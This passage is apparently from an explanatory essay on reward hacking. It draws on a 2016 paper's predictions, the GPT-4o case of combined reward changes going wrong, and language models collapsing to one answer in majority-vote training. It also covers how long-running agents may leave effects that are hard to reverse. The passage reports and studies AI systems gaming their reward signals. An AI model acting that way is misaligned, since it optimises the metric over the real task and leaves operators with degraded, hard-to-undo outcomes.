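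The 2016 paper gives several reasons to expect more serious trouble from advanced systems. It argues that a more complex agent, with more strategies available, is more likely to have some way of hacking its reward, just as a more complex program is more likely to contain bugs. It also predicts more severe problems with more complicated reward functions. The GPT-4o case supports the concern about reward functions, since changes that had looked good separately went wrong in combination. With ten reward signals there are 45 pairs to test, before anyone varies their weights. The paper also points out that such problems often go unnoticed inside a larger system, which is why Wager and colleagues developed their method.

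Its concern about systems that act over long periods has less direct support. The funding study shows that an early advantage can matter for eight years, but people and institutions amplified that advantage, not a learning agent. The language models that collapsed during majority-vote training are a closer match, because nothing in their reward would have led them to stop giving the same answer to everything. But their developers could stop the training and restore an earlier copy.

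Going back is harder once a system has changed its surroundings. Restoring an old ranking algorithm does not remove the links a page gained while the new one was in use, and correcting a funding rule does not bring back researchers who have stopped applying. An agent that runs for months could leave many such effects before a comparison revealed the problem, even if its operators could replace the agent in a day.
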